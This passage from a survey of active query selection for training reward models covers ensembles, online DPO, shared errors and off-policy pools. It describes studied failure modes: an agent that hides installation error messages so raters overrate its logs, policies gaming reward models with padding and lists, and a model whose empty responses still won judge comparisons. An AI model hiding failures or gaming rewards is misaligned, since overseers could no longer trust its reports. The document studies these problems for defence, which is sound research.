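This explains why uncertainty sampling failed, but not why ensemble disagreement did, because disagreement is supposed to discount the raters' variability. The other conjecture is that the ensemble's members were too alike, since errors that all the members share produce no disagreement. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with a new final layer, and trained on a random half of the comparisons.

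If this explanation is right, staying close to a pretrained model involves a trade-off. It lets a reward model learn from few labels, but it also keeps the members of an ensemble similar. Gleave and Irving suggest training several separate language models or using thousands of ensemble members, but they did not test either remedy, so the cause remains a conjecture.

### Adding variety to uncertainty

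Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, blamed repetition as well as poor uncertainty estimates. They used the same human judgements but chose queries in large batches, which makes near-duplicates more likely, a problem Biyik and colleagues also guard against. When Melo and colleagues selected by information gain, only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

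Their method scores each pair by

information gain + β × novelty of the prompt,

where β sets the balance between the two terms. The novelty term uses the language model's internal representation of each prompt. It is high when a prompt lies far from other prompts and when few of its neighbours are already in the training data. After each pick, the program recounts the labelled neighbours, which pushes the next pick towards a different subject.

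With this rule, the reward model predicted people's judgements of the Reddit summaries as well as it did with random selection, but needed 33 per cent fewer labels. On news articles, which the training data did not include, it needed 68 per cent fewer. Information gain alone gave no benefit on the Reddit posts, in line with Gleave and Irving's result, but it helped on the news articles. When Melo and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the pattern on the Reddit posts held, and information gain alone still gave no benefit.

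Repetition explains the earlier failure less well, because Gleave and Irving's program chose among 16 random pairs each time, which already spread its queries across many posts. The result also seems at odds with *B-Pref*, where variety alone did not help. This may be because the robot had one task to learn, while the Reddit posts covered thousands of subjects. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted raters' answers and did not train a policy on it.

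### No consistent gain in online DPO

In *online* DPO, unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a selection rule pairs some of them, and a judge chooses the better response in each pair. The algorithm then updates the policy and repeats these steps, so the candidate responses change as the policy does.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random selection with a two-stage rule. The rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to its response y. Among those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the score that DPO gives each response:

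β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π_ref is the starting model and β is a fixed constant.

Only the rule's choice of prompts is based on uncertainty, although Oh and colleagues describe the whole rule that way. The second stage favours pairs on which the policy is most confident, the reverse of uncertainty sampling. It also cannot rank pairs at first, because the policy and the starting model are then identical and every difference is zero. The experiment therefore tests one rule that takes little compute, and its result does not carry over to ensembles.

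Four open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, were trained on prompts concerning harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained policy to the starting model. The judges were reward models and versions of GPT-5. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each. The two-stage rule took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection.

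The slower, two-stage rule protected one fragile model, Gemma-2B, on the harmlessness prompts. Under random selection, Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed, and its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. The two-stage rule kept its accuracy almost unchanged. This protection did not extend to general instructions. With one judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both rules. With another judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points under the two-stage rule and none under random selection.

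Win rates did not reveal these collapses. In one example, Gemma-2B's responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, but the policy's win rate had risen above 70 per cent.

### Large gains from large gaps

Melikidze and colleagues, whose pool of responses from 30 models was described earlier, found that the choice of pairs mattered a great deal. They proposed two new rules for choosing pairs. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the first function's highest-scoring response with the second's lowest-scoring one. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, found by comparing an optimistic score for one response with a pessimistic score for the other.

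For each rule, Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the untrained starting point on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. They treat differences below 0.008 for the DPO model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| Rule | Pairs it favours | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
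| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One likely best, one likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Fixed pair of models | A large Qwen model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, the rule that relies most on estimated uncertainty, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and its small lead for reward models was within the noise. The gains came from pairing good responses with bad ones. A rule that used no uncertainty estimate gained 0.111 and 0.318 by having the judge score all 30 responses and pairing the best with the worst. The ensemble's main contribution was finding pairs like these while the judge scored only two responses per prompt.

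The fixed pair of Qwen models, with the larger model's response always preferred, gave the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model. Evidently, a policy can learn what to imitate from these comparisons, but a reward model learns little from them about judging other responses.

The saving in labels also depended on whether the comparisons were used to fine-tune a model or to train a reward model. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the complete dataset without active selection. Random selection did well for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues take this as a sign that variety matters more than large gaps when training them.

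### How both results can hold

Both the failure in online DPO and the success with 30 models involved rules that favour large predicted gaps, so that preference alone cannot explain the different results. The results may differ because the predictions came from different sources. Oh and colleagues used predictions from the policy in training, whose implicit rewards reflect what it has already learned, while Melikidze and colleagues used a separate ensemble trained on the judge's answers.

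The response pools differed even more. In online DPO, all the responses to a prompt came from one model, so they were probably similar in quality. Oh and colleagues suggest that almost any pair from such a pool is useful for training the policy that wrote it. A pool from 30 models of very different sizes contains much larger gaps in quality, which a random pair often misses.

The two papers also measured performance differently. Oh and colleagues compared policies after a fixed number of training steps, which would hide any advantage of a selection rule that learned faster but reached the same final performance. Melikidze and colleagues tracked performance as the number of comparisons grew. More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's lead over random selection in fine-tuning came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers. Its leads on mathematics and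 instruction following were about 0.03 and 0.02.

These explanations are plausible, but neither paper tested them. A test could run DeltaUCB on responses from the current policy, or the two-stage rule on responses from 30 models. Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving for ensemble disagreement, also with responses from the current policy, but part of that saving came from continuous updating, so it does not show whether the explanations are right. Another possibility, discussed in a later section, is that uncertainty rules use queries on behaviour the policy no longer produces.

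### The case for random selection

Random selection needs no estimate of uncertainty, so a bad estimate cannot skew the selection. It also preserves the pool's mix of comparisons. If the reward model cannot fit everyone's preferences, its scores under random selection still represent each response's average win rate against the pool, given the conditions described earlier. Under an uncertainty rule, the mix depends on the reward model's own changing predictions, so the scores cannot be interpreted this simply.

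Labels on randomly chosen pairs are also better for checking a reward model. Its accuracy on a random sample of pairs is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole pool, while its accuracy on the hardest pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. A team that selects training pairs by uncertainty therefore needs to set aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing.

The argument from cost depends on who answers the queries. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A rule that halved the labels but doubled the computing would have raised the total cost. Labels that require careful reading are more expensive. Gleave and Irving assumed that comparing two summaries takes five minutes, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years. The extra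 172 seconds per cycle in online DPO is less than the time for one such comparison. That overhead is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies cheap labels or when the rule saves no labels, but easy to justify if the rule saves even one expert judgement per cycle.

Random selection finds few examples of rare behaviour. If one candidate pair in 1,000 involves a dangerous mistake, 4,096 random queries will include about four such pairs. Selecting by estimated uncertainty could find more, provided the estimates are higher for those pairs than for others.

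### Tests that would settle the question

None of the tests above measured whether different selection rules lead the reward model to prefer different things. Most reported accuracy, a policy's score or a win rate, and two equally accurate reward models can make different mistakes. A direct test would train several reward models under each rule, using the same pool and raters, and have them all rank the same responses. Models trained under the same rule will differ somewhat by chance. If models trained under different rules differ by clearly more, even with plentiful labels, then the choice of rule changes the learned objective as well as the speed of learning.

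The next step would be to train a policy on each reward model and have people judge the results. Shin and colleagues' traffic task shows why measuring accuracy cannot replace this step, and the empty responses from Gemma-2B show why the judge that supplied the training labels should not be the policy's only evaluator.

Human raters would also have to answer new queries chosen by the competing rules. The tests so far used either answers that people had already given or judgments from programs or AI judges. Asking several people about each pair would let researchers separate disagreement among raters from the reward model's errors, a distinction that ensemble methods depend on.

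The remaining gap in the evidence is scale. Oh and colleagues trained models of at most 7 billion parameters and leave open whether their result holds above 70 billion. Melo and colleagues used a 140-billion-parameter model, but they kept it frozen and trained only small networks on top of it. These experiments usually use three runs per condition, which is too few when a single collapsed run can move an average by ten points.

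## What neither disagreement nor raters reveal

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensembles shared many mistakes. A rule that selects pairs by disagreement ranks the pairs with shared mistakes last, because the members agree on them. A rater's answer could correct these mistakes, but only if the pair reaches a rater who can see what is wrong with it.

### Four models that favour long answers

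Suppose four reward models have all learned to add 2 points for length. One candidate pair compares a padded answer with a true score of 1 and a short answer with a true score of 2. Another contains two jokes of equal length, the first of which is better by 0.5. The models share no error on the jokes, but each has a larger error of its own.

| Pair | Predicted gaps | Chance that the first item wins (%) | Average (%) | True rate (%) | Variance |
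|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer, short answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 71, 73, 73, 75 | 73 | 27 | 0.0002 |
| Better joke, worse joke | −0.5, 0, 1.0, 1.5 | 38, 50, 73, 82 | 61 | 62 | 0.031 |

Ensemble disagreement selects the jokes over the padded answer, even though the average prediction is off by less than 2 points on the jokes and by 46 on the padded answer. Uncertainty sampling also selects the jokes, because their average prediction of 61 is closer to 50 than the padded answer's 73. As raters answer more questions about jokes, the models' separate errors shrink and disagreement falls. This looks like progress, but the models keep their bonus for length until a query happens to compare answers of different lengths.

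### Ensembles that share their errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed the problem with real reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They could build an ensemble of five from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tunings of a single run.

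The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they scored the preferred Reddit summary higher 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 16 policy outputs for the same prompt, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different outputs first more than half the time. When one model was used to choose an output, models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while models from other runs scored it much lower. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about ensembles built on one pretrained model, although Eisenstein and colleagues did not use their ensembles to select queries.

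They used the ensembles to score responses instead. Ensembles and single models each picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model scored each pick against the starting policy's summary. The pick scored higher 90 per cent of the time for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 per cent for single models.

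Even the more varied ensembles had errors that every member shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot policy against one, about half its answers were lists. Only about 8 per cent of the responses in the training comparisons were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in the training data, but far from the data all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

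A disagreement rule would therefore select few comparisons involving the lists just when raters' answers would be most useful. It would still catch some of the errors that a changing policy uncovers, because those errors produce disagreement. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

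### What more reward models can add

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward model as a random draw from a training procedure, and writes r̄ for the average over all draws. It proves that a policy optimised for the mean of an ensemble of n models earns a true reward that approaches what a policy optimised for r̄ would earn, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore recovers the intended reward if r̄ is that reward, but averaging more models doesn't remove a bias in the training procedure.

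The disagreement used to choose queries measures how far the ensemble members scatter around r̄. Adding members makes this measurement more precise but gives no information about how far r̄ is from the intended reward.

That distance matters more the harder developers train the policy. In the paper's setting, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of a response by exp(r/λ), where r is its score and λ is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When λ is 1, a score that is too high by 1 makes a response about 2.7 times too likely relative to accurately scored ones. When λ is 0.1, the same error makes it about 22,000 times too likely, even though the ensemble's disagreement about the response is unchanged.

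Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the blind spot explicit. In their simplest case, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all J judges share and a part u that is its own, and these parts are independent. Then

variance of the average judge's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The second formula does not include the shared part. If four judges each have an error variance of 1 and half of that variance is shared, their average has an error variance of 0.625 and their disagreement is 0.375. If nine-tenths is shared, the average's error variance rises to 0.925 while the disagreement falls to 0.075.

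The scores alone can't reveal an error that every model shares, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, four models that wrongly add 2 points for length produce exactly the same scores as four accurate models would if raters really valued length that much. Only information from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

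Afrin and Shihab also warn of disagreement that carries no useful information. If two judges' raw scores differ only by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, the judges still predict the same answers from raters. A rule that compares predicted preferences rather than raw scores avoids this problem.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, a panel of four reward models from three model families reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would reduce error only as much as 1.8 independent models. The true figures may be somewhat better, because they measured error against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares.

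A small pilot compared prompts chosen for high disagreement with random ones over three rounds of DPO. Choosing prompts for disagreement raised a separate judge's score by 0.023 on average, but with three training seeds the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. The pilot also could not test whether this selection corrects errors the panel members share, because the preference labels came from the panel's average.

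### Questions that are hard to answer

If the missing information has to come from raters, the selection rule matters because it affects the quality of their answers. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. The robot can split that range in half by asking whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the user cannot tell those speeds apart.

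Their target was volume removal, a rule then popular in robotics that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. For two options it maximises the average of

1 − P² − (1 − P)²,

where P is the chance, under one candidate reward function, that the rater picks the first option. This is largest when P is one half under every candidate, so showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible value. Information gain gives that query a value of zero, because it subtracts the rater's own uncertainty. In four simulated tasks it led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and slightly fewer than random selection. People also rated its questions easier, both in two simulations and with a physical robot.

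However, information gain is calculated from the reward model's predictions, which can be a poor measure of difficulty for language. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted about as large a score gap on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed. A rule that relied on those predictions would treat many contested pairs as easy. The finding is also some evidence against the conjecture that uncertainty sampling fails on text because it selects pairs on which people disagree. If the model's uncertainty is unrelated to annotators' disagreement, selecting uncertain pairs should not pick out contested ones more often.

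Selection can still help when answers are noisy. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) corrupted the labels in three standard classification datasets, either evenly or mostly on hard cases. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on all three, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy averaged over the label budgets. On breast-cancer diagnoses, errors concentrated on hard cases cut this lead by about one point more than evenly spread errors did, at six of the eight noise levels. On the other two datasets, the effects of the two error patterns did not reliably differ. The average lead never turned negative, even with 30 per cent of the labels wrong.

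Preferences are a harder case because two people often disagree about a pair without either being mistaken. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) suggests choosing data for information gain while limiting the expected noise, and warns against sending the most uncertain cases to unreliable labellers. To apply this to comparisons, developers would need an estimate of each pair's noise that does not come from the reward model.

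With clean labels, Uy found that uncertainty sampling improved a classifier's overall accuracy on data from a gamma-ray telescope but worsened its ranking of the cases it was most confident about. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the classifier detected 3.2 percentage points fewer real signals than under random selection. This result may matter more for reward models than Uy's results on noise, because policy training pushes responses towards the top of the reward model's ranking. Uy did not test reward models, but a similar loss at the top of the ranking could outweigh better accuracy on close calls.

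### What a pair draws attention to

A rater's answer also depends on what the rater notices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express stable preferences, while the act of annotating creates others that correspond to no prior preference at all. *Asking Smarter Questions* models one part of this, the attention a rater gives to each feature in each query:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum over features of β × w × d)).

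Here w is a feature's true weight, d is the amount of that feature in A minus the amount in B, and β is the rater's attention to the feature.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee past a person and a laptop. Each unit of distance from the person adds 1 to the reward, and each unit from the laptop adds 2. Path A stays 2 units further from the person than path B but 1.5 units closer to the laptop. A rater who attends fully to both (β = 1) sees a reward gap of 2 − 3 = −1 and prefers A 27 per cent of the time. A rater who watches only the person sees a gap of 2 and prefers A 88 per cent of the time. If the reward model assumes full attention and already has the right weight for the person, it can fit the second rater's answers only by giving the laptop no weight.

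The paper's robot first works out from earlier demonstrations which features its teacher neglected. It discards what it had inferred about those features, so that information gain selects queries about them, and it tells the rater which features to watch. When it learns from the answers, it sets β to zero for all other features. In simulation, discarding the inferences about neglected features alone raised the reward by 13 per cent after five queries, compared with standard active learning. In a study with twelve people, discarding these inferences and telling raters what to watch each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it further. The experimenters told participants what the robot should prioritize and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test what happens when the robot identifies the wrong ones.

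With one neglected feature, the simulated robot's reward rose over the first few explained queries and then declined because the rater's attention was too narrow. Answers based only on distance from the person don't show how to trade that distance against the laptop's safety, so the weight on the person grew at the expense of the other features. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The instructions therefore affect which trade-offs the reward model can learn, even when the pairs stay the same. The paper proposes widening the rater's attention as the robot resolves each feature, but has not tested this.

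### What the rater cannot see

A careful rater with plenty of time will still reward the wrong behaviour if the evidence is missing. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their beliefs. In their main example, an AI agent installs graphics software and the rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a short piece of code to its command.

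For example, suppose leaving the software uninstalled is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −4, and one with a hidden error is worth −6, since nobody then knows to fix it. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent never tried to install the software and a 10 per cent chance that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values the silent log at −0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers it to the visible error 97 per cent of the time, although the hidden failure is the worse outcome. Hiding errors lowers the agent's reward only when the rater thinks that more than two-thirds of silent logs conceal a failure.

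Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better by making the rater overestimate it. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, where the policy gives up real performance to keep the rater from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with detail nobody wants. They prove that if a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater, any policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with a policy that is truly best. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them does not help.

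Disagreement between the members of an ensemble does not reveal the problem either. They all learn from the same answers given by misled raters, so they can all come to score the silent log higher. More comparisons of the same logs would make them more confident in that ranking.

A developer who knew exactly what raters see and believe could correct for their limited view, but not always completely. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can learn only an average of the two cases' values from raters' answers. If raters consider both cases equally likely and the average is 5, the values could be 5 and 5, or 0 for the honest command and 10 for the one that hides errors. More comparisons cannot rule out the second possibility, and a reward model with those values would still reward hiding. In four small tests with simulated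 raters, modelling the rater's beliefs produced the best policy three times and ordinary RLHF never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler precaution for some cases, which is to train the reward model only on what the rater saw. The reward model then cannot learn to associate the rater's approval with details the rater didn't see. But it would still score a log with no error messages above one with a visible error, as long as raters assume that no message means nothing went wrong.

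### Which remedies find which errors

More varied ensembles can expose errors that arise from one pretraining run or from chance in fine-tuning, because another model may not share them, but they cannot expose a mistake that every member learns from the raters' answers. Pretraining each member separately also takes a lot of compute. Combining existing models from different families takes less, but Afrin and Shihab's panel shows that this may add little independence.

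Selecting some queries at random lets raters judge pairs about which no model is uncertain. Suppose a developer picks 400 of 4,000 queries at random, and pairs like the padded and short answers make up 2 per cent of the pool. Raters then judge about eight such pairs. If the models predict a rate of 73 per cent and the true rate is 27 per cent, seven judgements are typically enough to favour the true rate by odds of more than 20 to 1. Much rarer pairs may not turn up at all. The developer must also think to sort the pairs by answer length, because errors on 2 per cent of pairs barely change overall accuracy. Random queries reveal nothing about behaviour absent from the pool or about hidden error messages, which mislead raters as much on random pairs as on selected ones.

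Better-informed raters can catch what ordinary raters miss. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few costly judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. In the installation example, a rater with the full record would prefer the visible error 88 per cent of the time, so judging a handful of such pairs both with and without the record would expose the problem. But an informed rater who receives only the most disputed pairs may never see the silent log. Randomly choosing some pairs for full inspection would guard against that.

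For some tasks, a program can provide the outside check, for example by testing whether the installed software runs. Another AI judge is a weaker substitute. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of them part of the panel. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they cannot both have measured quality well on the open-ended prompts.

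## Should comparisons come from the current policy or from elsewhere?

A selection rule can only pick comparisons from its candidate pool, so the source of the pool matters. One option is to fill it with the current policy's behaviour, because the reward model has to score that behaviour during training. The other is to include behaviour from other sources, because the policy's recent behaviour may not include the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

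### Why early labels stop being enough

Christiano and colleagues tested a fixed pool of comparisons. They gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, from a policy that had learned nothing yet, and then trained the policy without collecting any more. As in their test of random queries, a program supplied the answers.

The reward models captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally sequence endlessly. An untrained player misses the ball most of the time, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

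More early labels might not have helped. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a misspecified reward model trained on the starting policy's responses. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the scores that best fit those responses are generally not the ones that best fit the policy's later responses.

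For example, suppose raters like longer answers up to 200 words and dislike them beyond that, but the reward model can only represent reward as a straight line in length. If the starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, and training pushes the policy towards 400 words. Comparisons between answers of around 400 words would have produced a line that slopes downwards.

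Labeling the policy's current responses would correct the line. Ackermann and colleagues consider this too costly and slow, so they reweight the old labels instead, as the next section discusses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the latest policy's responses, which sped up training and improved the policy.

### Queries about behaviour the policy has abandoned

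Even a pool that comes entirely from the policy can be out of date. Many robotics algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer to reuse for training, and they pick their queries from it too. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these outdated queries are why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random selection.

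Hu and colleagues imagine a robot trying to pick up blocks. The selection rule chooses a query that teaches the robot not to hurt people, which improves the reward model, but the robot still doesn't know how to grasp a block. They call this query-policy misalignment and treat the query as wasted, though someone who cared mainly about safety might think it was the better question.

Their navigation experiment shows the problem. An agent on a flat square had to travel from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), moving at most one unit in each direction per step. Each run allowed only eight queries. Each query compared two clips of five steps, and a program picked the clip that stayed closer to the goal. Every run began with a random query. After that, one version chose at random from the stored clips, another chose the clips on which the reward models' predictions differed most, and a third chose clips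 from the agent's latest behaviour.

Both random selection and ensemble disagreement typically picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Querying recent behaviour taught the agent to reach the goal much faster. The learned reward differed from the true one but penalised detours more sharply, which gave the agent better guidance.

Hu and colleagues' fix takes little code. For most tasks, they restricted queries to the policy's ten most recent trajectories and picked pairs from them at random, using a single reward model. They also drew half of the policy's training data from those trajectories and cut each labelled clip into many shorter ones. On a simulated walking task with 100 queries, the full method scored 803, compared with 389 for a standard algorithm that chose queries by ensemble disagreement and 949 for training on the true reward. These are averages of five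 runs that varied widely. Changing only how queries were chosen also considerably improved results on the three walking and running tasks where they tried it. In a small test with 100 answers from two people, the full method again beat the standard algorithm.

That comparison changed the selection rule as well as the pool. In a cleaner test, Hu and colleagues kept the new method but drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent behaviour. Performance fell in both cases. They explain that a query from the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance.

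The pool can also be too narrow. A buffer of five trajectories did not always beat one of ten, perhaps because clips from so few trajectories are nearly alike.

Hu and colleagues support the approach with a bound. If the learned reward is wrong by ε on average over what the current policy does, the estimate of that policy's long-run value is wrong on average by at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before it, and α is the error that the learning algorithm adds when it estimates long-run value. With γ at 0.99, the first term is 100ε. Accuracy on current behaviour therefore matters a great deal. But the bound covers only the value of what the policy already does, and to improve, a policy must also judge actions it seldom takes.

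The older clips in this test showed behaviour the policy no longer produced, much of it from when the policy was worse. The fall in performance is therefore good evidence against collecting comparisons of the policy's past behaviour, but only weak evidence against collecting comparisons of situations it has never encountered.

Misalignment also cannot explain every failure of uncertainty-based selection. Hu and colleagues note that misalignment does not arise in algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour. Oh and colleagues took all their responses from the current policy, and their two-stage rule still showed no consistent gain. Gleave and Irving measured only the reward model's accuracy, so their queries had no policy to be misaligned with.

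### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

The argument for taking comparisons from elsewhere starts with behaviour that raters never see. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with the trolley problem, where a conductor can divert a train heading towards people onto another track. One reward function favours harming as few people as possible, and another forbids diverting the train into anybody. In their example, training includes only cases where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other.

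| People on current track | People on other track | First reward function | Second reward function | Common in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Divert | Divert | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | Stay | Stay | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay | No |

Both reward functions fit the labels for the first two situations perfectly, however many labels there are. Policies trained on the two functions would behave identically until one of them met the third situation. The members of an ensemble might well disagree about that situation, but a selection rule cannot use their disagreement if the situation is not in the pool.

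Querying the current policy does not help here either, because the policy only chooses whether to divert the train. The environment determines how many people are on each track.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, generates its own queries. It first learns a model of the environment from exploration, which predicts what would follow from any sequence of actions. It then searches for imaginary trajectories that would be useful to label, shows them to a user, and retrains an ensemble of reward models on the user's labels. When the user is satisfied, an agent plans its actions using the learned reward. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing two trajectories, although Reddy and colleagues say comparisons could also work.

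The ideal query would most improve the final agent, but finding it is intractable. ReQueST instead uses four simpler objectives and creates a separate trajectory for each. The last column describes the trajectories they produced in a car-racing game.

| Objective | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | Find behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
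| Highest predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car follows the road and makes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Most novel | Cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stays still |

The second objective shows the user the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, before any agent acts on it. This objective does not depend on disagreement, so it can expose an error that every member of the ensemble shares, provided the error gives bad behaviour a high score.

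A search this free could produce nonsense that no user can judge. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is one of the four objectives, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the model of the environment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for unlikely trajectories. Suppose a plausible trajectory has J = 5 and log p = −2, and a bizarre one has J = 9 and log p = −12. With λ at 0.1, they score 4.8 and 7.8, and the user sees the bizarre one. With λ at 1, they score 3 and −3, and the user sees the plausible one.

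The best setting depended on the task. Car racing worked best when every query had to follow the learned model of the environment, because users would struggle to interpret queries that didn't. The usefulness of the objectives also varied. Removing the lowest-reward queries hurt performance most in car racing, where unsafe states are rare unless the method looks for them. In a navigation task, removing the uncertain queries hurt most.

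In the navigation task, the agent started training in the lower left of a map, near its goal and far from a trap in the upper right. In the test, it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap. Two baselines queried real behaviour from training, one from a policy that maximised the current learned reward and the other from a policy that moved at random. Neither policy came near the trap often. The baselines' reward models recognised no unsafe states, and their agents got caught in the trap 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

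The highest-reward queries also revealed a mistake in the reward model. The first demonstrations showed neutral states in the lower left and good states at the goal, further up and to the right. From these, the reward model predicted that states even further in that direction would also be good. ReQueST then placed its highest-reward queries in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral.

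However, Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that unrestricted queries would do well. They set λ to zero, gave ReQueST a correct model of movement, and let each query jump to any point on the map. Programs that knew the true reward stood in for human users, and each result came from three runs. Querying random points from the whole map also taught the reward model about the task, though more slowly, so much of the advantage over the baselines came from drawing queries from a wider pool. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

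### Imaginary queries with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, on a platform with no walls. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring the platform to supply data for the model of the environment, and were told to avoid the edge. To supply data for the reward model, one contractor watched clips generated by that environment model and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The contractor spent ten hours on 500 clips of random behaviour and 200 clips with very high or very low predicted reward.

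ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agent fell over the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. All of ReQueST's falls during training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. Repeating the process without the trajectories containing those mistakes made no significant difference to the final agent's safety. The ReQueST agent performed worse than the ordinary agent, eating two apples on average instead of all three.

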